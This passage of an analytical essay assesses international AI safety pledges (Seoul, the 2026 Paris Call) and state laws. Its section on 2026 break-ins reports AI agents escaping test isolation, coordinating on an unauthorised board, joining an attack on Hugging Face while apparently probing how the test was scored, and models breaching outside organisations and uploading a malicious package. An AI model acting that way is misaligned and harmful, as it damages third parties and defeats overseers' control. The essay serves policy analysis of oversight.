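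Governments mostly promise to improve their laws. They recognise a need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, and commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also promise, in much tougher language, to "ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities, but this covers only standards that a national authority has "established or recognized". A country without such standards therefore has nothing to enforce, though the EU's AI Act already provides some.

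The third area is early warning. The signatories recognise the value of better reporting on serious incidents and of agreed categories for them. They will also look into "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but do not commit to creating one. The Paris Call refers to the Norwegian and Finnish appeal and takes up its concern with testing, but does not propose an institution.

Verification seems to have been a late addition to the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch text and the Élysée's version list it among the areas where results are urgent, next to transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the version on the Canadian prime minister's website has the same sentence without it. Some government must have cared enough to ask for the addition, though it changes little in practice because the commitments that follow never use the word.

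The Paris Call sets no dates for its promises, no threshold at which a developer has to stop, and no penalties. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed that the French presidency's announcement specified neither a timetable nor sanctions, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content. But he said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before."

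The Seoul deadline got nine companies to publish a framework, which makes the lack of a deadline in the Paris Call harder to excuse. The French presidency presented the Call as the first text to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response, but sixteen companies had made more precise commitments in 2024. The Call was new in that heads of government and company executives signed the same document, so a government can now hold a company to a text that both have endorsed.

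Some governments plan to continue the work. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the UK institute's expertise and wants AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, called for closer exchanges on assessing risk, but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. A common framework will have to allow for these differences.

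### The break-ins of 2026

The incidents of 2026 are the hardest test of these promises, because they involved the kind of danger governments had described at Bletchley. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

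Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April. One model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, and Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches.

All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The most relevant promise was to assess risks before and during training, and in a sense they were keeping it, since the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins happened during evaluations. But the Seoul text included no promise to carry out the evaluations safely. Its security measures were meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, not to keep an agent inside its test environment. The thresholds in the companies' frameworks mostly concerned what a model could help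 a user do. The Paris statement and the New Delhi commitments contained nothing that would have helped.

The companies had also made no promise about how fast they would report an incident. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic's earliest breach became public more than three months after it happened.

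The Seoul commitments therefore failed to prevent what they were partly written to prevent, but they may have helped a little afterwards. They ask companies to be open and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate and let them publish their findings, and Anthropic described its failures in some detail. Public pressure would probably have forced much of this anyway.

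The Paris Call would cover such incidents better, because it requires developers who sign it to be able to shut down agents during internal work. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, as did Hugging Face, the best-known victim. Google and Meta, the other two companies that disclosed breaches, did not.

### Whether soft promises became law

The best defence of the summits is that legislators later turned some of the promises made there into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers much of what companies promised in Seoul: thresholds, measures to reduce risk, and the role of outside evaluators. If it breaks the law or fails to follow its own framework, it can be fined up to $1 million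 per violation. The legislators noted in the act that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently.

New York's law for frontier developers takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has also passed a statute. In Europe, the code of practice under the AI Act also requires a safety framework and a report on each model, and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* described "promising advances" in the code's first drafts soon after the Paris summit, when safety advocates had little else to celebrate.

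However, all of these laws might have come anyway, since legislators were already trying to regulate frontier models before the Seoul summit in May 2024. EU negotiators had agreed on duties for the most powerful general-purpose models in December 2023. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill that would have required developers to write safety protocols and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

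But Wiener also wrote the law that Newsom signed a year later, which was much easier to accept. By then a dozen companies had published frameworks, so a duty to publish one was a small burden for them, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. The European code could likewise call for frameworks that most of the large developers already had. The summits therefore probably influenced what these laws contained more than whether legislators passed any. That is an achievement, though smaller than defenders of the summits tend to claim.

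The laws also retain weaknesses of the voluntary commitments. California requires developers to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers could argue that this rule did not require OpenAI to report it. The state also holds each developer to a framework that the developer writes, so a company can reduce its duties by changing the text, as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and gives its reasons. Anthropic's revised policy took effect less than two months after the California law, which did not require the company to keep its pledge to pause.
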